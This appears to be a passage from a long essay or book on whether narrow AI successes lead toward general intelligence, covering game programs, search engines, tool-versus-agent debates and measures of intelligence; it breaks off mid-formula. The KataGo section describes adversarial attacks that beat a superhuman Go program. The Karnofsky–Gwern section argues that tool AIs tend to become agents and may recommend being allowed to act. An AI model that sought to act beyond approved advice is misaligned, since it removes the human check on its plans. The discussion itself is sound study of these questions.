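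In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) listed four fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence "is on a continuum with general intelligence". She found people describing Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in turn as a first step toward something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she named common sense as the obstacle that such descriptions overlook. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) gives a more careful version of her view, that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from everyday human intelligence and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This version is easier to defend because it allows that some narrow advances do apply.

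Two other speakers at the workshop disagreed about whether to call a chess program intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", which means choosing among many possible ways of tackling a problem. A chess program has only one way, so it never has to choose. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which hosted the workshop, was more willing to call competence in a narrow domain intelligent. But someone could accept Krakauer's use of the word and still doubt that better chess programs are a step toward general intelligence.

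### When a narrow success is a step

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with some of Mitchell's criticism but thought she was wrong to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and could do "few-shot learning". A user typed a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, and the model usually continued the pattern without being retrained or reprogrammed. It often got sums wrong that a pocket calculator would get right, but Ngo thought it was a step toward general intelligence because it could attempt many tasks that its makers had not singled out in advance.

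He also granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as computer games, and tasks with little. He thought Moravec's paradox gives reason both to doubt and to expect further progress. If chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, perhaps mathematics and physics would too. That does not follow from the games alone, since chess and Go have a fixed board and a finite number of positions, while mathematics is open-ended. But machines' success at these games does weaken the assumption that whatever is hard for people must be far off for machines.

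The first-step objection holds against a particular success only if that success leaves about as much work remaining as before. This happens when the method relies on something that other tasks lack, such as a complete list of legal moves, and when the narrow task never requires whatever makes the others hard. Engineers can test this by applying the method to an unfamiliar task and measuring how much they have to build again. The objection fails if much of the job is already done.

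Bergstrom and West apply the first-step objection to newer language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course. They object to the view that these models can't yet do mathematics or write good scientific papers but are bound to improve. The optimists were right about mathematics, which has since become one of the models' strengths. But Bergstrom and West's target is closer to Bar-Hillel's than to Dreyfus's, because language models can already attempt many kinds of task and the dispute is over how well they will eventually do them.

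### From chess to Go

Go was the first hard test of Deep Blue's method. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so two moves by each player can lead to almost 4 billion positions, compared with about 810,000 in chess. A good evaluation function is also hard to write for Go, because one distant stone can decide whether a large group is captured.

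Deep Blue's method largely failed this check. According to Plaat, Go needed two new ideas. One was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which sampled some moves instead of trying to examine them all. The other was to replace hand-written scores with neural networks, which learn from examples. Even so, programs stayed at about the level of a strong amateur for years, and experts in computer games thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. The new programs still looked ahead and scored positions, as Deep Blue had.

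Google DeepMind's AlphaGo brought the new ideas together. In 2016 David Silver and colleagues described how they had trained it:

1. They gave a neural network about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and trained it to predict the human's next move. This "policy network" guessed correctly 57 per cent of the time.
2. They had the policy network play against versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
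3. They trained a second network, the "value network", to look at a position and estimate who would win.

During a game, the policy network suggests moves, the value network judges the positions they lead to, and the search decides where to look next. In the simplified form used by AlphaGo's successors, it follows whichever move has the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has hardly tried.

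Take c as 1 and suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move X 80 times, with an average result of 0.55 and a probability of 0.5 from the policy network. It has tried move Y 15 times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives X about 0.61 and Y about 0.69, so the search tries Y next, even though X has the higher average. If Y does badly, its average falls and the search returns to X. When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

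AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo had started from human games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did without them, and its successor AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The engineers gave AlphaZero the rules and a network with random settings, so its first games were nonsense. It improved by repeating a loop:

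1. The program plays a game against itself, running 800 simulations before each move.
2. It records how often the search tried each move, and who won in the end.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses, so the network improves by imitating them.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which makes the search better too.

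Silver and colleagues published these results in 2018:

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | won 91 per cent of games against Elmo, a champion program |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | won 61 per cent of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times are misleading, because DeepMind used some 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. A person who played ten games of chess a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000, so AlphaZero's chess training amounted to some 200 such lifetimes. During play, it examined only about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, but its network was much better at selecting which positions to examine.

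MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, does not use the rules of the game during its search. AlphaZero needs them to work out what the board will look like after a move. MuZero instead learns three networks. The first turns what is on the board or screen into a list of numbers, the second predicts how a move will change those numbers, and the third uses them to estimate which moves are good and who is winning. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they are useful for predicting moves, rewards and results.

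MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games from the screen, and in the median game it beat random play by about twenty times as much as a human tester did. The testers were not champions, and most had practised each game for only about two hours. For its main Atari results, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer must do many things correctly before scoring any points.

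AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network could play only one game. The chess network could not play shogi, which has a different board size and different pieces, so DeepMind trained a new network from random settings for each game. Calling AlphaZero "a program that plays three games" hides the fact that it was three separately trained networks.

AlphaZero does much better than Deep Blue on the check proposed above. To move it from chess to Go, people had to supply the new rules and a way of representing the board, but they did not need to write a new evaluation function. The method still required a clear result at the end of each game and a way to play millions of games quickly, and the woman with the improvident brother has neither. AlphaZero was therefore a real step from one board game toward many, but a much smaller step toward tasks like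 hers.

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, uses this history to argue that AI researchers are good at overcoming obstacles. After Deep Blue, programs still could not master Go. Then AlphaGo did, and a more general version of its algorithm mastered other games too. This record makes it unwise to treat any present failure as permanent, but it includes only obstacles that were overcome and does not show how long the next one will last. Dreyfus's 1965 comparison with alchemy suggests another reply. He conceded that people had eventually turned lead into gold, but only after they gave up alchemy and studied the nucleus. Similarly, programs mastered Go only after researchers had replaced much of the method that worked for chess.

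### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program trained much as AlphaZero was, plays far better than any human professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tried to beat it by training an "adversary" program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was therefore learning to beat one particular opponent rather than to play Go well in general.

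The first adversary won more than 99 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under a scoring rule common in computer Go. Many Go players objected that KataGo had won under the rules people normally use.

The 2023 version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reported an attack that this objection does not apply to. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained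 with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs.

People could also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. Although the adversary beat KataGo, which beat nearly every human player, it was a poor player that ordinary amateurs could beat.

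In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. They then trained a fresh adversary against each defended program. These adversaries won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the ring.

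KataGo still beats people who play normal Go, so these results do not mean that it was never superhuman. They do show why the definition of "superhuman" needs its stated conditions, since KataGo's results against professionals did not show how it would do against an opponent searching for its weaknesses. The comparison with people is also a little unfair to KataGo, because nobody can stop a human champion from learning while playing millions of games against him to find his blind spot. But a champion who lost a huge group to a trick would be watching for it in the next game, while KataGo's network does not change between games.

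### Whether chess improves other abilities in people

If learning chess made people better at mathematics or reasoning, that would be some evidence that chess exercises a general ability. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have tested for this effect using meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

Sala and Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis covered 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. On average, children who took the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher in mathematics, reading and other mental tests than children who did not. That would move an average pupil from the middle of a class of a hundred to about 37th from the top. Sala and Gobet warned, however, that almost none of the studies had given the comparison group another new activity. The gains might have come from the novelty or from an enthusiastic teacher, and any interesting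 game might have helped as much.

Later work supports the warning. In two experiments published in 2017, Sala and Gobet compared chess lessons with lessons in draughts and Go, and found no clear advantage for chess in mathematical problem-solving. A trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools found no effect on mathematics scores a year after the lessons ended. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of mental training, including chess and music. Once they allowed for weak comparison groups and journals' preference for positive results, the benefit to unrelated abilities was close to zero.

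Chess players score somewhat higher than other people on tests of mental ability. The training studies suggest this is mostly because able people are more likely to take up the game and stay with it.

Practice at chess mainly improves people's chess, and in this respect they resemble AlphaZero. But people already have general intelligence when they start. A child who has just learned how the knight moves can already talk, tie her shoes and tell when her opponent is bored, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that people use broad abilities to learn chess, but it did not follow that a machine would acquire those abilities by learning the game.

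### Whether human performance is a ceiling

Game programs have also served as evidence that machines need not stop at the human level. If human skill were close to the limit, programs should have improved quickly while they were weak, slowed as they approached the champions, and then levelled off near their strength.

Chess programs overtook the human champions and kept improving. Mac Hack played like a modest amateur in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on an ordinary personal computer, without special chips like Deep Blue's. AlphaZero and later versions of Stockfish are much stronger than Deep Fritz.

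Go programs passed through the human range faster. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo about a decade after Monte Carlo tree search was introduced. In October 2017, nineteen months after that match, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that defeated him by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days, passing the older version's strength after about 36 hours. That training time excludes the years of research behind the method, but it is still significant that the program kept improving after it reached human strength.

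Perfect play sets a ceiling on how well a game can be played. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, so no program can beat a perfect opponent. Nobody knows how far the best chess programs are from perfect play, though the 839 draws in AlphaZero's match with Stockfish may be a sign that the gap is shrinking. Human champions turned out to be well below the ceiling in chess and Go, but how far people fall short of it has to be determined separately for each task.

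The way a machine learns can also limit it. AlphaGo's first network only imitated human moves, and on its own it was much weaker than a professional. The program surpassed people because it went on to learn from winning and losing, which anyone who knows the rules can judge, even if they play far worse than the program. No such rules determine whether a eulogy or a peace treaty succeeds, and a machine that learned only from people's opinions of its work might never get much better than those people could recognise.

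## Search engines, tools and collections of tools, 1998 to 2026

Unlike chess, which has rules that determine who has won, web search has no rule that determines which page best answers a question. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. Search engines therefore rely on the judgement of users, who choose among the results, and of people who link one page to another. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford University, described Google, a search engine that made unusually good use of those links.

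### How a search engine works

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks it anything:

1. A program called a crawler downloads a page from a list of known addresses, stores the text and adds the addresses of any linked pages to its list. It then moves on to the next address, and later returns to pages that may have changed.
2. Another program builds an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists each word along with the pages on which the word appears.
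3. When a query arrives, the engine looks up each word in the index, finds the pages that the lists have in common, and sorts those pages by a score.

Suppose the index lists pages 2, 5 and 9 under "plum" and pages 5, 7 and 9 under "jam". For the query "plum jam", the engine compares the two lists and finds pages 5 and 9 in both. It doesn't have to reread any page, so the answer takes a fraction of a second.

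Millions of web pages may contain both words of a two-word query, so the order of the results matters a great deal. The 1998 version of Google scored a page partly by where the words appeared on it, how close together they were, and which words other pages used in links to it. It also used PageRank, a measure of a page's importance that does not depend on the query.

PageRank treats a link as a vote, and votes from pages with a high PageRank count for more. A page's PageRank is the share of time that someone browsing the web at random would spend on it in the long run. At each step, this person follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, known as the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web.

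Take a web of only three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Random jumps give each page 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05. The rest comes from links, and a page with two links divides its vote equally between them:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2)

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2 + B)

The computer starts by giving every page the same score. It puts those scores into the right-hand sides to get new ones, and repeats this until the scores stop changing.

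| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| After two rounds | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| After three rounds | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final scores | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C ranks first because both of the other pages link to it. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as much as B because all of C's vote goes to A, while only half of A's vote goes to B. Brin and Page reported that an ordinary workstation could do this calculation for 26 million pages in a few hours.

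The computer can do this arithmetic without understanding any of the pages. Someone who adds a link has usually read the page and thought it worth recommending, and PageRank combines millions of these judgements, so it works less well when links do not reflect honest opinions. Once a high rank was worth money, people built networks of worthless pages to link to the pages they wanted to promote, and search companies have been fighting these networks ever since.

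### What is superhuman about a search engine

A search engine exceeds people in coverage, speed and recall. Google's 1998 index held about 24 million pages. Someone who read a page a minute without sleeping would need about 46 years to read them all, and by then would have forgotten most of their contents.

A search engine can cover far more of the web than any person could and still leave much of it out. The computer scientists Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in 1999 that no search engine had indexed more than about 16 per cent of the public web. Crawlers also miss pages that nobody links to and private material such as emails.

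In research on search engines, "recall" more exactly means the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. A system can store every document and still have low recall. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers search about 40,000 documents for use in a large lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant ones, but they had found only about a fifth. The system returned every document that contained the words they searched for, but some of the people involved in an accident had avoided the word "accident" and written about an "unfortunate situation". Modern search engines also look for related words, which helps, but they still depend heavily on what the user types.

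A search engine's user has to come up with the question, judge the results and decide what to do with them. Suppose a father notices a rash on his son's arm. He has to decide whether it is worth looking up, find words to describe it, choose between a hospital's website and a page that sells ointment, and decide whether to call a doctor. The search engine only finds the pages, though it does so far faster than any librarian could.

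In *Nick Bostrom*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Bostrom whether the systems run by Google, Twitter and Facebook might together be approaching superintelligence. Bostrom replied that it depends mostly on how one defines vague concepts such as intelligence and the human level. He called Google's search engine "obviously superhuman" at retrieving text and images, but said it could not do a vast set of other things at all. He compared it to a computer that multiplies very large numbers, which has "one spike of super intelligence" and no ability in any other field.

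Fridman suggested that Google's search engine was closer to Deep Blue than to AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself. Bostrom agreed that the ability to learn, especially to become good at something unfamiliar without special programming, is an important part of general intelligence. A search engine's index grows every day, but indexing more cookery pages, for example, only gives the engine more pages to find and brings it no closer to planning a dinner.

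Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare Google's search engine to a person with savant syndrome, whose one extraordinary ability does not extend to other tasks. The comparison understates how narrow a search engine is, because a savant who can name the weekday of any date can usually also follow a conversation and recognise family members.

### Whether the person and the search engine form one system

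A search engine does nothing until someone uses it, so perhaps the superhuman system is the person and the engine together. The pair can find things that no unaided person could. But the advantage disappears against another person with the same search engine, just as it does between two accountants with calculators.

Genewein and colleagues mention a test that separates a machine's contribution from that of its users. A machine would count as superintelligent if it did as well alone as with a large group of people. A search engine fails this test badly, since without people it would have no queries to answer and no links to count. Genewein and colleagues prefer their own definition, partly because the test may give the false impression that people would have no role left. People would still have to use the machine to produce things they found worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to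 its thinking.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are literally parts of their users' minds. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what her memory does for her.

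Clark and Chalmers counted something a person consults as part of the mind only if it met certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts it without question, and he wrote down its contents because he had once accepted them as true. A search engine on a phone meets the first two conditions but usually fails the others, because most users have never seen the pages before and have good reason to doubt some of them. Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would usually fail too, although some files on a person's own computer might pass.

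Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. Otto's notebook affects what he does, but so do his glasses and his bus timetable. Defenders of the extended mind reply that the notebook, unlike the glasses, holds information that guides Otto's actions as a belief would. Whichever side is right, the wide range of things Otto and the notebook can do together comes from Otto. He likes art, finds the right bus and knows how to behave in a museum, while the notebook stores an address.

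Even so, the abilities of a person and a tool together may not be the sum of their separate abilities, because relying on a tool can change the person. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on this question. In the first, people answered easy or difficult trivia questions and then named the colours in which words were printed. After difficult questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google" than of other brand names. The researchers took this as a sign that the questions had made people think about looking up the answers.

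In another experiment, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase everything. Those who expected it to be saved remembered fewer of the statements, even when the researchers had asked them to remember. In the last experiment, people often remembered which folder held a statement better than the statement itself. Sparrow and her colleagues compared this to a married couple in which each relies on the other to remember certain things.

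The first result failed to replicate in 2018, when Colin Camerer and a large group of colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, including the colour-naming one. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated. Camerer's group did not repeat the experiments on saved files. In 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only when they had reason to think the saving was reliable.

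There is therefore some evidence that people make less effort to remember what a computer will keep for them, but little evidence that hard questions automatically make them think of Google. Most of these experiments involved remembering trivia for a few minutes. They do not measure whether years of using search engines leave people knowing too little to judge the results, which would matter more to the father looking up a rash.

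### The dispute over tools and agents

A person who uses a search engine or a route planner decides what to do with the answer. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this could remain true even of machines with general intelligence. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of such machines, and criticised it for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

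His model was Google Maps, which was already far better than he was at planning routes. As he described it, the program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky reduced the difference between tools and agents to a single step:

1. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data.
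2. A tool then explains the calculation to its user, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the main alternatives. An agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they can leave out the instruction to act. He saw no reason why such a program would try to deceive anyone, since no part of it is designed to get its advice accepted. He pointed out that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, including Google Search and the chess program Rybka, and concluded that this should be the default picture of general AI. He also considered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data, and replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend that people collect more.

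Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that Google Maps was a poor guide to machines as complex as a human brain. People can easily follow what Google Maps does because its task is simple, but even some narrow programs of the time were harder to follow. One prize-winning entry in a competition to predict people's film ratings combined 107 methods, so it would have been hard to work out why it predicted three stars for a film.

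He also thought that Karnofsky's second step, explaining the plan to the user, hid much of the difficulty. A driver knows what arriving twenty minutes late means, so a map and an arrival time give her nearly all the information she needs. A plan to reorganise a country's hospitals would have thousands of effects, and the program would have to choose which to mention. Suppose a woman asks for the cheapest way to heat her house over the winter, and the best-scoring plan leaves the spare room so cold that the pipes freeze. She would reject the plan if the summary mentioned the pipes, but to include them the program must have some idea of what she would mind.

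Even after Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky's proposal has the advantage that a person who must approve each plan has a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. That chance is good for a driving route, which the user can check against a map, but much worse for a plan too complicated for anyone to understand.

A separate objection is that people will not want to stop at tools. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two arguments for this, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose a bank's software takes an hour to assess a loan and an employee takes another hour to check the result. If the software became instantaneous, the process would still take an hour, only twice as fast as before. Any further improvement has to come from removing the employee, and the bank gains more by doing this as the software gets better.

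In Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves in advance. Chess is an extreme case, however, because the program can evaluate a position better than its human partner can, whereas the owner of the cold house has information about her own wishes that the heating program lacks.

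Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a program learn and think. A program that can decide which data to examine, or how long to work on a problem, gets better results than one that must treat everything alike. A crawler does this in a small way when it chooses which page to download next. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can refrain from acting. An agent should therefore do at least as well, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

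That proviso matters because an agent can do harm while learning when not to act. If it learns about medicines by giving them to patients, it may harm people who would have been safe with a tool restricted to old records. Choosing data is also much less risky than spending money or operating machinery. A company could let a program choose what to read and still require a person to approve anything it did in the world.

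The line between advice and action also becomes less clear when many people follow the same advice. Google Maps only displays a route, but Gwern notes that thousands of drivers follow it and change the traffic. Directions that would save one driver five minutes may block a side street when everyone gets them. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might recommend that it be allowed to act. When someone asks a capable AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the AI is itself an unusually powerful resource, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. Its owner would then have a reason to stop using it only as a tool, even if the AI had no desire to act.

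Gwern has so far predicted what companies would build better than Karnofsky has. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems act more like agents because customers want this. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, even when nobody intends that. The popularity of agents counts against Karnofsky's view that tools would be the default, but he could still be right that a powerful tool is possible and would be safer.

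### Drexler's services

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about a single machine with general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone would need to build such a machine. He proposed that AI could become superintelligent as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and another check the designs for faults. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services".

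A fixed list of services could not be comprehensive, because people keep inventing new tasks. Drexler's solution was to include the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan, and nobody sells any. One service collects examples, a second trains a program on them, a third tests it, and the hospital receives a program that only reads scans. The collection has gained an ability, although no program in it has become more general.

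Drexler separated the ability to learn new tasks from the ability to do them, which people usually have together. A doctor who learns to read a new kind of scan can then read those scans herself and use what she has learned on her next problem. In Drexler's scheme, development services learn new tasks and create the products that perform them. The services that develop AI can also improve one another, so progress could become very fast without any one machine rewriting itself.

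This is a serious alternative to Bostrom's picture of a superintelligence as a single intellect, but it does not rule that picture out. A company that could buy all these services could presumably also build a general agent, and Gwern's economic argument would give it a reason to. Drexler did not deny this. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

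It is also unclear how much work divides into limited tasks. Translating a contract has an obvious beginning and end, but running a company does not, because part of the job is noticing problems that nobody has assigned to anyone. A customer could ask a service to look for such problems, but someone would still have to connect what it found to the rest of the company's work.

### What coordinates the parts

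In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They expect companies to prefer cheap specialised agents for most tasks, because the most capable models are too expensive for routine work. Shared standards for communication would then let the agents find one another and exchange work.

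They give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report. They assume that none of the four agents could have produced it alone.

Unlike the other agents, Agent A has to understand what the customer wants, divide the work sensibly and notice if C has confused revenue with profit. If A can do this only for financial reports, the group is a narrow system made of narrow parts. But if A can do it for almost any request, it already has much of the general intelligence that the patchwork is supposed to explain.

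A simple program could combine a search engine, a route planner and a calculator by sending each request to the right one. The combined system could handle "17 × 43" and "the way to the station". A woman might also ask it where to hold her mother's eightieth birthday lunch, given that her mother can't manage stairs and her brother is not speaking to her aunt. The search engine could find restaurants without steps, the route planner could compare journeys and the calculator could split the bill. But something has to work out that these are the right questions, and that the table should be large enough for the brother and the aunt to sit apart.

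Programmers could write instructions for birthday lunches, but not for every combination of tools. With a hundred tools, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 ways to use three in succession, and most tasks need more than three steps. Fixed instructions work for requests that someone foresaw. For other requests, the coordinator needs a way to decide what to do in unfamiliar situations, which is a large part of what general intelligence means.

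The coordinator does not need to be very skilled at everything it coordinates. A family doctor can send a patient to a heart surgeon without being able to operate, provided she recognises the symptoms and understands the surgeon's report. Similarly, a machine with wide but ordinary abilities could direct many superhuman specialists if it had enough knowledge to detect their errors. The combined system might count as a superintelligence even though the coordinator alone would not.

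The AI agents that work in groups today are rarely narrow. Genewein and colleagues write that the agents' specialisation is often superficial. Commonly, they are all copies of one general model, with one copy told to act as a programmer and another as a reviewer. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the gain in efficiency to many copies working at the same time. The success of these groups is therefore weak evidence that a collection of calculators and search engines could become general.

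A group may not need a coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could arise without one if agents bought services from one another, much as a city gets its bread without an official planning the deliveries. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that agents can settle into complementary roles by responding to one another's signals, but that "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

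Human examples of this kind of order are less helpful than they seem, because their members already have general intelligence. Bakers and their customers can all handle unfamiliar problems, and prices only help them coordinate their plans. In the 2020 interview, Bostrom said that the scientific community, viewed as a mind, is vastly more intelligent than any individual. He called this a bit of a metaphor, and the scientists in that community already have general intelligence too. PageRank also depends on people, since its few lines of arithmetic coordinate the opinions of millions who never met.

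Fletcher and Khan offer a more detailed account of what coordination involves. They think advanced AI is more likely to come from a combination of models, tools, people and institutions than from one model, and they analyse such combinations with a scheme devised by the management theorist Stafford Beer. Beer held that any organisation able to survive in a changing world must do five things:

1. carry out its basic work;
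2. keep its working units from getting in one another's way;
3. allocate resources among them;
4. watch the outside world and prepare for change;
5. maintain a purpose, and balance present needs against future ones.

Fletcher and Khan judge that current language models are strong at the first of Beer's five functions and weak at the other four. A calculator or a search engine performs only the first, and adding a hundred more such tools would not supply the rest. Beer thought that no central manager could direct everything in detail, so the five functions may be spread across an organisation. His scheme is therefore compatible with a patchwork with no single general coordinator. However, he designed it to diagnose weaknesses in organisations, and a machine might have something corresponding to all five functions and still be bad at unfamiliar tasks.

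General intelligence can arise from the organisation of parts that lack it. A single neuron can do very little, and nobody supposes that the brain contains one especially clever neuron that directs the rest. But evolution and years of learning have given neurons rich connections, while a calculator and a search engine exchange nothing unless someone links them. The difficult part is finding the right organisation, and having more tools helps little with that.

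Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing for a patchwork intelligence by checking whether a group of agents regularly solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The test would need to give the best single member as much time and computing power as the whole group, or the group might win by doing more work. Testing each member separately would not be enough because, according to *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, better communication alone can make a group start to coordinate, with no change in any of the agents.

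## The dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity, 2007 to 2026

Testing whether a collection of tools has become general requires a way to measure generality. Psychologists have measured something like it in people for more than a century, and in 2007 two AI researchers proposed a measure meant to work for any machine. Researchers still disagree about whether a single number is enough. If it is, a calculator has a small amount of what a superintelligence would have a lot of. Otherwise, calling a machine "more intelligent than a person" may mean little without saying at which tasks.

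### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects and found that those who did well in one usually did well in the others. Scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, a pattern usually called the "positive manifold", as it is in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021). Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, or g, that contributes to every test. In a typical set of mental tests, g accounts for a little under half of the differences between people's scores.

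These correlations make a bookkeeper's skill at sums fair evidence of her other abilities, but a calculator's skill at sums isn't evidence that it can do anything else.

The difference arises because g describes a population rather than an individual. Spearman found his correlations among people, whose brains have much the same design, so his results don't show how arithmetic and reading ability are related in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about language models, which can score above the human average on IQ tests. They write that, at best, performance on the puzzles in these tests correlates with broader abilities only in humans.

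### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent. They compared dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who learns will notice and change the guess.

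The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which may be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, and **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including the probabilities of any random events.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
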